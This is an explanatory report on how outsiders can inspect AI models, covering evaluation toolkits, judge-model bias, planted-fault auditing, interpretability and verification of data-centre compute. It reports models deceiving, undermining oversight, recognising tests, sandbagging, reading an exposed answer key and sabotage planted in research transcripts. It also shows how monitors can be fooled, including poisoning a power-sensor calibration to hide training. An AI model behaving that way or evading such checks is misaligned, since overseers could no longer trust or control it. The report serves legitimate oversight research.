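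Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 20 of 1,000 questions from the official account and to 50 of the same 1,000 from the anonymous ones. The gap is 3 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.8 points, so the two kinds of account are almost certainly getting different treatment. The comparison doesn't show whether the model or the company's filters caused the difference.

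An inspector using an anonymous account can test only models that are already on sale, and usually cannot see their full reasoning. A thousand dangerous questions may also look like a test, no matter who sends them, and may lead the company to close the account. If the company's terms forbid false identities, the inspector will need a legal right to use them.

Samples from actual use contain no test for the model to recognise. But inspecting them seriously intrudes on privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking. The inspector also depends on the company to keep complete records and hand over a fair sample. Even METR's wide access at Anthropic excludes customers' data.

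Transluce's access to OpenAI is narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, sets out the terms of a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff may read many transcripts from training and evaluation runs and use some Transluce tools. But the terms don't mention customers' conversations, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

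Users can supply their own records instead. For *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of how people rely on AI for personal decisions, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a tool through which 52 people donated their chat histories, totalling 140,000 prompts. An inspector could use the same approach to look for misbehaviour without asking the company for anything. But 52 volunteers can't represent all users, and people who use a model for something illegal are unlikely to volunteer.

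### Whether sampling real use is enough

Maurice Chiodo, the auditor and mathematician, told Krywko that inspectors can't rely on test environments alone and have to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that having people evaluate random samples of real interactions is the answer: "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

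Only measurements in real driving exposed the gap between Volkswagen's emissions in laboratory tests and on the road. But the researchers were testing cars that people had already bought, and those cars kept polluting while regulators investigated.

Random samples also miss rare problems. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, an inspector who reads 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. In a test, inspectors can create the dangerous situation and repeat it thousands of times, but only if someone has thought of it.

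OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use. Watching real work revealed new problems, as Chiodo would expect, but only after they had happened, which is Steinhardt's objection. Because few people had access, the company could act before a wider release. Outside inspectors would learn most from samples taken at that stage, but they can't get them through anonymous accounts or donated chats while only the company's staff are using the model.

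## Building and calibrating tools that measure AI behaviour

Running an AI agent on 100 tasks, ten times each, produces millions of tokens of text (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*). Few teams could read all of that, so inspectors use software to run the tests and AI models to go through the results. Nonprofits and a government institute now maintain much of the software, but the AI models usually come from AI companies, sometimes from the one under inspection.

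### The toolkit and its makers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) describes its three components. A dataset holds the questions and target answers, a solver puts the questions to the model, and a scorer grades the replies. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the code. Apollo Research, another evaluator, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Shared software makes results easier to compare and gives more people a reason to look for faults. But a fault they all overlook could distort several evaluators' results at once.

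It is less clear who runs Inspect now. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (September 2026) still lists the institute as the author. However, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and Anthropic describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools. The London nonprofit Generality Labs maintains a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only contributors it has approved in advance can submit code changes, but anyone else who finds a faulty test can send in the logs that show the problem.

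Anthropic built Petri, which uses AI models to test another AI model. The user writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer. An "auditor" model invents a situation, plays the people and tools in it, and talks with the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other misbehaviour. At Petri's launch in October 2025, Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and drew out several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios.

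In May 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri, its AI test tool, to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs now decides what future versions will test. But Anthropic designed the method and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has had a lot of practice with the test. Other companies can practise too, because the code is public.

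| Tool | What it does | Who built it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs tests and records the results | AISI | AISI, with its creator now at Meridian Labs |
| Inspect Evals | Supplies ready-made tests | AISI and other contributors | Generality Labs |
| Petri | Has one AI model probe another | Anthropic | Meridian Labs |
| Docent | Searches and summarises transcripts | Transluce | Transluce |
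| Judge models | Grade answers and transcripts | Often the large AI companies | The same companies |
| Natural language autoencoders | Turn a model's internal activity into text | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### The missing unit

A kilogram is the same in every country, and a laboratory can check its scale against a known mass. Tools that measure deception or dangerous capability in AI models can't be calibrated this way, because neither property has an agreed unit and nobody keeps a model that contains a known amount of either.

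Two sound tests for deception can give different results. Suppose one test counts a model's false answers to direct questions about its work, and another counts its reports that leave out a failed experiment. A model that never states a falsehood but omits the failure from 30 of 100 reports will score 0 per cent on the first test and 30 per cent on the second. Both tests have measured something real, but no reference standard can show which of them measured deception.

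A score also depends on details of the test that have nothing to do with the model's abilities. Meng and colleagues, who built Docent at Transluce, used it to look for such details in several well-known tests. In InterCode, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 68.6 per cent of the tasks. The researchers found with Docent that it kept trying to use programs that weren't installed. After they installed the programs and connected the model to the internet, it solved 78 per cent. It still failed 11 tasks on every attempt, but four of those were broken. One task was to identify the owner of an internet address, which had changed hands since the answer key was written.

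The error can also run the other way. In Cybench, a harder set of hacking exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task by reading the answer in a file that the test's builders had left exposed. When Meng and colleagues removed the answer, the model failed all ten attempts. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests, Claude refused to help plagiarise a short story after an error message mentioned a folder called "harmful_tools". It stopped refusing once the researchers removed "harmful" from the folder's name. An inspector who looked only at the score would have recorded the refusal without knowing that it depended on a label most real users would never supply.

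Work on common standards has so far dealt mostly with procedure. AISI said its collection of tests was meant partly to address the lack of shared measurement standards. Two laboratories that run the same test with the same software should get similar scores, but that agreement doesn't prove the test measures what it is meant to measure. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sells reference materials to chemists, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations measure risks and describes how to organise the work, but it contains no reference values.

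The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. That is close to true for unreleased models, but anyone can test a model that is on sale. Accreditation could confirm that an evaluator is competent and follows its stated methods, but two accredited evaluators could still define deception differently.

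Inspectors can keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and run every new version of a test on it. The copy's weights never change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, the test or its set-up must have changed. This detects drift in the test, as a chemist's reference sample does, but it can't establish whether the test is accurate, because nobody knows the model's true score.

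### Judges made by the companies under inspection

A judge model receives a transcript and a set of grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. Inspectors can repeat this thousands of times at little cost. Docent's search works the same way. In the sample code in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one OpenAI model reads 100 transcripts and notes the mistakes in each, and a larger OpenAI model sorts the notes into groups. The user chooses the models, but an inspector who copied the sample code while examining OpenAI would be grading with OpenAI's own models.

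Using the inspected company's own model as the judge creates risks besides deliberate rigging. The transcripts go to the company's computers, so the company could learn what the inspector is looking for. The company could also update the judge partway through an inspection, and scores from before and after the update would not be comparable. A judge with the same training as the model it grades may also share its blind spots. If both learned to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, the judge will not flag it.

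A model used as a judge may also favour its own answers. Those answers may really be better, so researchers compare the judge's preferences with people's. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues did so in 2023, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and the first version of Claude gave itself one about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure the bias was real. Those models are now obsolete, so the figures don't show how large the bias is in current judges. An inspector would have to repeat the comparison for each new judge.

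*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) estimates how much a shared blind spot might weaken an audit. It multiplies the chance that the auditor catches a fault the company missed by the chance that the evidence is good enough and the chance that the auditor reports it. For an outside firm that audits with the company's own family of models, the result is 8.9 per cent for most kinds of fault and 90 per cent for one kind. These figures follow from the paper's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The calculation also leaves out faults the firm's human staff would find themselves, so the real figures could be much higher. Still, it shows that a firm with no other ties to the company can add very little if it relies on the company's models.

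The obvious remedy is to use judges from several makers. If two judges each miss 20 per cent of deceptive transcripts, both will miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20 per cent if they miss the same ones. The second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest transcripts, and these mistakes are also unrelated, an inspector who follows up everything that either judge flags will have to look into 19 per cent of honest transcripts.

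An inspector can run an open-weight judge on a separate computer, so the company can't see the transcripts or change the judge, and other people can repeat the grading years later with the same weights. But the judge may be less capable than the model it grades and miss a subtle deception, and the largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. AISI's published guide to its testing infrastructure includes a part on running such models on a supercomputer, which few evaluators have.

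Inspectors can check whichever judge they choose by having experts grade, for example, 200 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then counting how often the experts and the judge disagree. Docent lets users store these human labels and can require the judge to cite the passage behind each verdict, which makes wrong verdicts much quicker to spot. Such checks are necessary because Docent's summaries "often contain false positives", as Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It advises users to have the model collect data from each transcript separately and to draw the conclusion themselves.

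### Calibration by planted faults

A radiation inspector can test a meter on a source of known strength. AI researchers do something similar when they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors, who don't know what it is, to find it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model from outside, as an inspector with only API access would. The difference in access probably explains much of the result, though four teams are too few to be sure.

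People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. *AuditBench* extends this approach to models with different hidden behaviours, some harder to expose than others, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same faults.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform in tests of their abilities. It used ten models and one team of auditors, which its organisers say was not enough to estimate a detection rate. A team that classified eight out of ten models correctly, for example, could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. The researchers also tried several of the more promising methods only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming, so those methods may not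 work for auditors who don't know this in advance.

A calibration exercise also has to keep its organisers honest, because they could adjust the marking once they see the replies. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes precautions against this:

1. The researchers fixed their plan and judging rules before they trained any of the models that the auditor would examine.
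2. They planted the flaws and sealed the list on 9 November 2026.
3. On 16 November they let a language model question the flawed models. It could send in patients' details and see the predictions, but could not look inside.
4. They froze its replies the next day, and only then compared them with the list.

One of the planted flaws made a prediction model treat unconsciousness as a good sign in patients at risk of death or dependency. The flaw changed the prediction for only 1 per cent of the patients in the training data, but it shifted their odds by a factor of about 47 on average. The language model found it in all three attempts. It did equally well on three other flaws of the same type, including one that reversed the effect of age. An ordinary audit script also found all four.

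Three successes out of three are limited evidence, because a tool that finds a flaw only 37 per cent of the time will still find it three times in a row about one time in 20. These prediction models are also much easier to audit than a chatbot, because an auditor can change a patient's age, leave everything else the same, and see how the prediction changes.

Auditors did much worse when the evidence was long and messy. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested people and AI models on complete records of AI safety research, some of which contained planted sabotage. Many of the auditors' reports on the sabotaged records missed every major act of sabotage. People proposed 259 fixes with a stated confidence, of which 64 (25 per cent) matched something the researchers had planted. Nine AI models proposed 1,067 such fixes, of which 191 (18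 per cent) matched. Some of the other fixes may have addressed genuine, unplanted mistakes. But the auditors were not much more confident about the fixes that matched, so a reader could not have used their confidence to identify those fixes.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly good tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 80 per cent of flawed models and 10 per cent of sound ones. If an inspector uses it on 1,000 models, of which 50 are flawed, it will flag 40 of the flawed models and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, will be correct.

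| Share of models that are flawed | Correct alarms per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The tool is the same in every row. When researchers plant flaws in half of their models, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct, but if flaws are rarer in a real inspection, a smaller share will be. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* finds the same pattern for its own auditors, whose alarms would be mostly false if sabotage were rare. That assumes the auditors would flag records as readily when sabotage is rare as they did in the experiment, which may not be true.

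An inspector can use a second tool to recheck the 135 models that the first one flagged. If the second tool has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag 32 flawed models and about ten sound ones. About 77 per cent of the double alarms will be correct, but requiring both alarms will miss 18 of the 50 flawed models. If both tools rely on the same judge model, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes and add no new evidence.

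A detection rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* calls for both wherever someone has measured an auditor's performance. Both rates also depend on the kind of flaw, so a tool that reliably finds flaws planted by researchers may miss one that arose by accident during training. An inspector who calibrates a tool only on flawed models supplied by the inspected company still depends on that company, like a nuclear inspector who borrows the factory's calibration source. Outsiders can avoid this by planting their own flaws in open-weight models.

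### Reading a model's internal activity

An inspector with enough access can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers call this interpretability. One method is to record these numbers while the model processes many honest and many dishonest statements, look for a pattern that differs between the two, and then check for that pattern in a new answer. Researchers can test whether a pattern affects the answer by suppressing it and running the model again.

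One user tried a tool of this kind from Transluce on the open-weight model Llama, which had counted no letter r in the word "berry". The tool showed activity linked to currencies and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed that activity, Llama correctly counted two.

The same technique helps with models that recognise tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Anthropic's researchers found activity inside the model associated with being tested. When they suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The experiment required access to the model's internals, so an outsider who could only ask the model questions could not have run it.

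More recently, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. Such tools may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning for inspectors to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain its models completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

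Lindsey also argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that read internal activity directly. These methods are hard to evaluate because a translation of that activity can read well and still be wrong, and nobody has an independent record of what the model was "thinking" to compare it with. Planted flaws help here too, because researchers can check whether the translation mentions them.

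Finding a problem inside a model is also much more informative than finding none, because an inspector who finds no sign of deception may have looked for the wrong pattern. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators should not require an explanation of how an AI system works inside before authorising it, though they accept that internal inspection produces useful evidence. Medical boards license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons' brains work. They rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability, and the power to withdraw the licence. Konrad and colleagues want regulators to set similar conditions for each specific use of an AI system and to authorise only systems that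 meet all of them. They point out that even medicine falls short on monitoring, since the documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices included a forward-looking study of performance after sale.

Their main evidence comes from a clinical experiment. Researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its answers, but they could not use what they had detected to correct those answers. This is a serious weakness for a hospital that wants a safe system. The method is better suited to an inspector, who has to detect the problem and can leave the repair to the company. The experiment suggests that looking inside a model can reveal things that its answers do not show.

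The comparison with surgeons is also weaker for a model that may recognise when it is being examined, because licensing depends on a record of performance that such a model could distort. Konrad and colleagues concede part of this, agreeing that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim and is necessary wherever no other signal is reliable. But they object to making it the test that every system must pass. That objection seems right, because a clean result proves little.

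Internal inspection also makes the inspector more dependent on the company. An outsider needs either the weights or access to the company's own computers to read a closed model's internal activity. A few outsiders are starting to get access to the computers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire can develop its methods on open-weight models and test them on flaws planted in those models before it arrives. It still has to recalibrate the methods on OpenAI's models, because a pattern that indicates deception in one model may mean something else in another.

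## Measuring computing power and training from outside

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips and several months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can photograph the buildings, estimate the electricity and trace many of the chips through sales records, so computing power is the part of AI closest to what nuclear inspectors measure. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) notes that computing power is quantifiable and that only a few companies have enough of it.

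### Satellite images, permits and chip sales

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and large data centres usually keep their cooling equipment outdoors. The research group Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with backup generators and a substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and look up how much heat such units normally remove. They then allow for heat from lights and power supplies to estimate the power available to the computers.

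At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied about 212 MW. Epoch AI has tuned the model used here on sites with known values, so the match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it would otherwise be. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook another type of cooler for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

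Analysts can check the images against permits. Companies in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and they often install enough generators to run the whole site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining such sources because neither permits nor company publications are reliable enough alone. That study draws on Epoch AI's project, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimates.

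To estimate computing capacity from power, analysts also need to know which chips the facility contains. If nobody has disclosed this, analysts infer it from estimates of which companies own which chips, and assume that chips go into use about three months after sale.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies these methods to a site in Inner Mongolia, China. The analysts judged that a building was running when coloured smears in the images showed its fans turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above one building and counted another as unfinished because there was a crane over it. By August they counted three buildings in operation and estimated the site's power at 170 MW. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means about 120 to 240 MW.

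The table compares Horinger with two American sites, using figures from Epoch AI, including those in *Google Omaha* and its overview of data centres. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
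| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.9 kW |

On these estimates, a megawatt in Memphis provides about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt in Horinger. Guessing the wrong chip could therefore cause a larger error than miscounting the fans.

Outside measurement also misses sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below 100 MW are easier to miss, and together they could hold many chips.

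### From megawatts to operations

Suppose a data centre has 100 MW for its computers, and each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network. The site then holds roughly 70,000 chips. If each can do 10^15 operations a second (an operation is a single addition or multiplication) and training uses 40 per cent of that speed, 90 days of work comes to:

70,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

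A former US rule required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This site would exceed that number of operations in about 41 days.

If the power figure is off by a factor of 1.4, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^26. The number format matters even more, because an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which would double the result. Epoch AI believes most leading companies use 8-bit numbers for training. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish this site from one a hundred times smaller, but not to enforce a limit of exactly 2 × 10^26.

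A cloud company could make the same calculation with much better data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's total from logs and bills and report it to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. Providers would probably have to share information, because a customer could otherwise stay under a limit by splitting the work among several providers.

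None of this shows what the operations were for. The 70,000 chips could be used to train one large model, run hundreds of small experiments or answer customers' questions. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plans to train models on them. If DeepSeek did train models there, the building would look much the same from above. Outside observers may not know who is using the chips either, because AI companies often rent computing power under secret contracts. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

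### Checking the work inside the data centre

Inspectors have to get closer to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check each other's large data centres. The operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would test whether the declaration was true and complete.

| Method | Who would build the device | Who must trust it | State in 2026 |
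|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the AI chips | Chip designers and factories | The inspector, who may distrust the maker, and the operator, who fears leaks | Exists on some chips, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Taps on network cables | Both sides together, or a supplier both have vetted | Both sides | Designs and an early pilot |
| Recomputing part of the work | The inspector supplies the machines, and the operator controls what leaves the room | Both sides | Early pilot, with no adversarial testing yet |
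| Power sensors | The inspector, using a design the operator has vetted | Both sides | Laboratory tests |
| Staff interviews | No device needed | The inspector, who has to judge whether staff are telling the truth | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |

**Reports from the chips.** The secure hardware that can certify a single answer could also sign a record of the model, code and data used in every job, if the chip runs only approved system software. Nvidia's H100 can already sign some of these reports, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before governments can rely on it. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that engineers usually can't repair such flaws in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would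 cost $120 billion.

**Network taps.** A large model is spread over many chips, which constantly exchange data. A tap copies a random sample of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. To capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign hardware next to the chips, and the operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler design, a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, but it can't help with undeclared clusters.

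In recomputation, the company would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals during training. The inspector would pick an interval at random, load the weights saved at its start, repeat the declared training on trusted machines, and check that the result roughly matched the next saved copy. If the company had faked 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

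Shorter intervals take less computing to repeat but require the company to store more copies of the weights. If the 90-day run above had 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would take 1,000 trusted chips more than a year. With 100,000 intervals it would take about four days, but the company would have to store 100,000 copies of the weights, which is at least 200 million gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A dishonest company might also construct copies that pass the check without having done the training, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

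Recomputation can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors could use power sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Total power is a weak test by itself, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that an operator might hide more work than the machine's entire declared capacity. They calculated that the operator could hide at most 5.9 per cent of capacity if inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions.

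The pattern of the current reveals more than the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. A program learned the patterns of these permitted activities and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among the requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

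The weak point was the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. Ordinary training still triggered the alarm, so an inspector who tested the monitor with it would have thought the monitor was working. Using a borrowed calibration source creates the same problem. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector.

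Developing a leading model typically involves hundreds of people, and a company that breaks the rules needs some of them to keep quiet. Inspectors could regularly interview staff in person about a narrow list of agreed topics, and offer whistleblowers rewards and anonymity. This requires no new technology, but a state could limit the secret to a few carefully chosen people. AI is also taking over much of the work, so fewer people may know what a company is doing.

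Few of the technical methods have been tested against a determined opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to install several of them on 16 H100 chips in a working data centre. A government-funded institute will attack the system using a plan that Lucid can't review in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody yet knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

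### What carries over from nuclear inspection

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments would be the easiest to copy, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by companies came next. Krawec rated a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre as least feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

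If such a body existed, its inspectors could use the IAEA's sampling formula. If an operator declared 70,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, checking 161 randomly chosen chips would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The chips would need serial numbers that are hard to forge. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, so that nobody can assemble a large number of them at a secret site, but many existing chips have no such tracking record.

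Other parts of the comparison with nuclear inspection fail. A state needs more plutonium to build a second bomb, but anyone who has trained a model can copy it in minutes and run it in another country. Nuclear inspectors found enriched uranium particles in an Iranian workshop even after Iran had renovated it, whereas a data centre may hold no trace of the models trained there once its disks have been erased.

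The amount of computing that matters also keeps shrinking, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The IAEA, by contrast, can use 8 kg of plutonium as its yardstick for decades. If the computing requirement halved every year, a model that takes 70,000 chips today would take fewer than 9,000 in three years. Those chips would need about 12 MW, and a site that small is much easier to overlook.

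Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock is alarming in itself. But banks, hospitals and film studios use AI chips, and most large collections of them are legal, so an inspector who finds 10,000 chips still has to find out what they are for.

### Could inspectors verify a slowdown?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. How far outsiders could verify a slowdown depends on what the companies agree to limit.

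OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A power meter can't check this, because a company with better data or methods can reach a lower loss with the same electricity. An inspector would have to run the model on an agreed set of texts. Kaplan (2026) also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could keep to the limit and still make its models more capable through that later training.

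A limit on computing power is easier to measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share used for each. An independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for improving its models' capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent and uses the rest mainly to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

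If a company with a million H100-equivalents accepts that 15 per cent cap, it may use 150,000 of them for such research. A satellite estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 could miss 400,000, far more than the allowance. Even with power sensors and recomputation, the company could hide the work of about 59,000 H100-equivalents in the best case Kimpson and colleagues calculated. That would raise its computing power for such research by almost two-fifths.

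Sensors also can't sort jobs by purpose. An AI agent that writes code for the company's next model uses the chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer. An auditor could check claimed customer work against the bills customers paid. To separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, however, the auditor would have to read the logs and question staff. Larsen and Dean concede that the boundary between the two kinds of research is hard to define.

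*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, points to nuclear arms control, where technical checks let rivals cooperate without trusting each other. It argues that AI inspectors could likewise combine instruments with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Amodo has a stake in the idea because it is building a pilot system with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. An imperfect system could still be useful, because a company would have to fool several kinds of check at once to cheat on a large scale.

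Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a slowdown within the United States would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Inspectors would then face states that can hide data centres, make their own chips and silence their staff, and current methods are weakest against these tactics.

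Outsiders could probably already detect a halt in the construction of giant data centres by watching for cranes, or the closure of a known one by watching whether its fans are turning. They can't tell from outside whether a company that is still serving customers has cut back its research. Auditors with access to logs, bills and staff could start checking for such cutbacks at cooperative American companies fairly soon, but the instruments that the United States and China would need to check each other are still in the laboratory.
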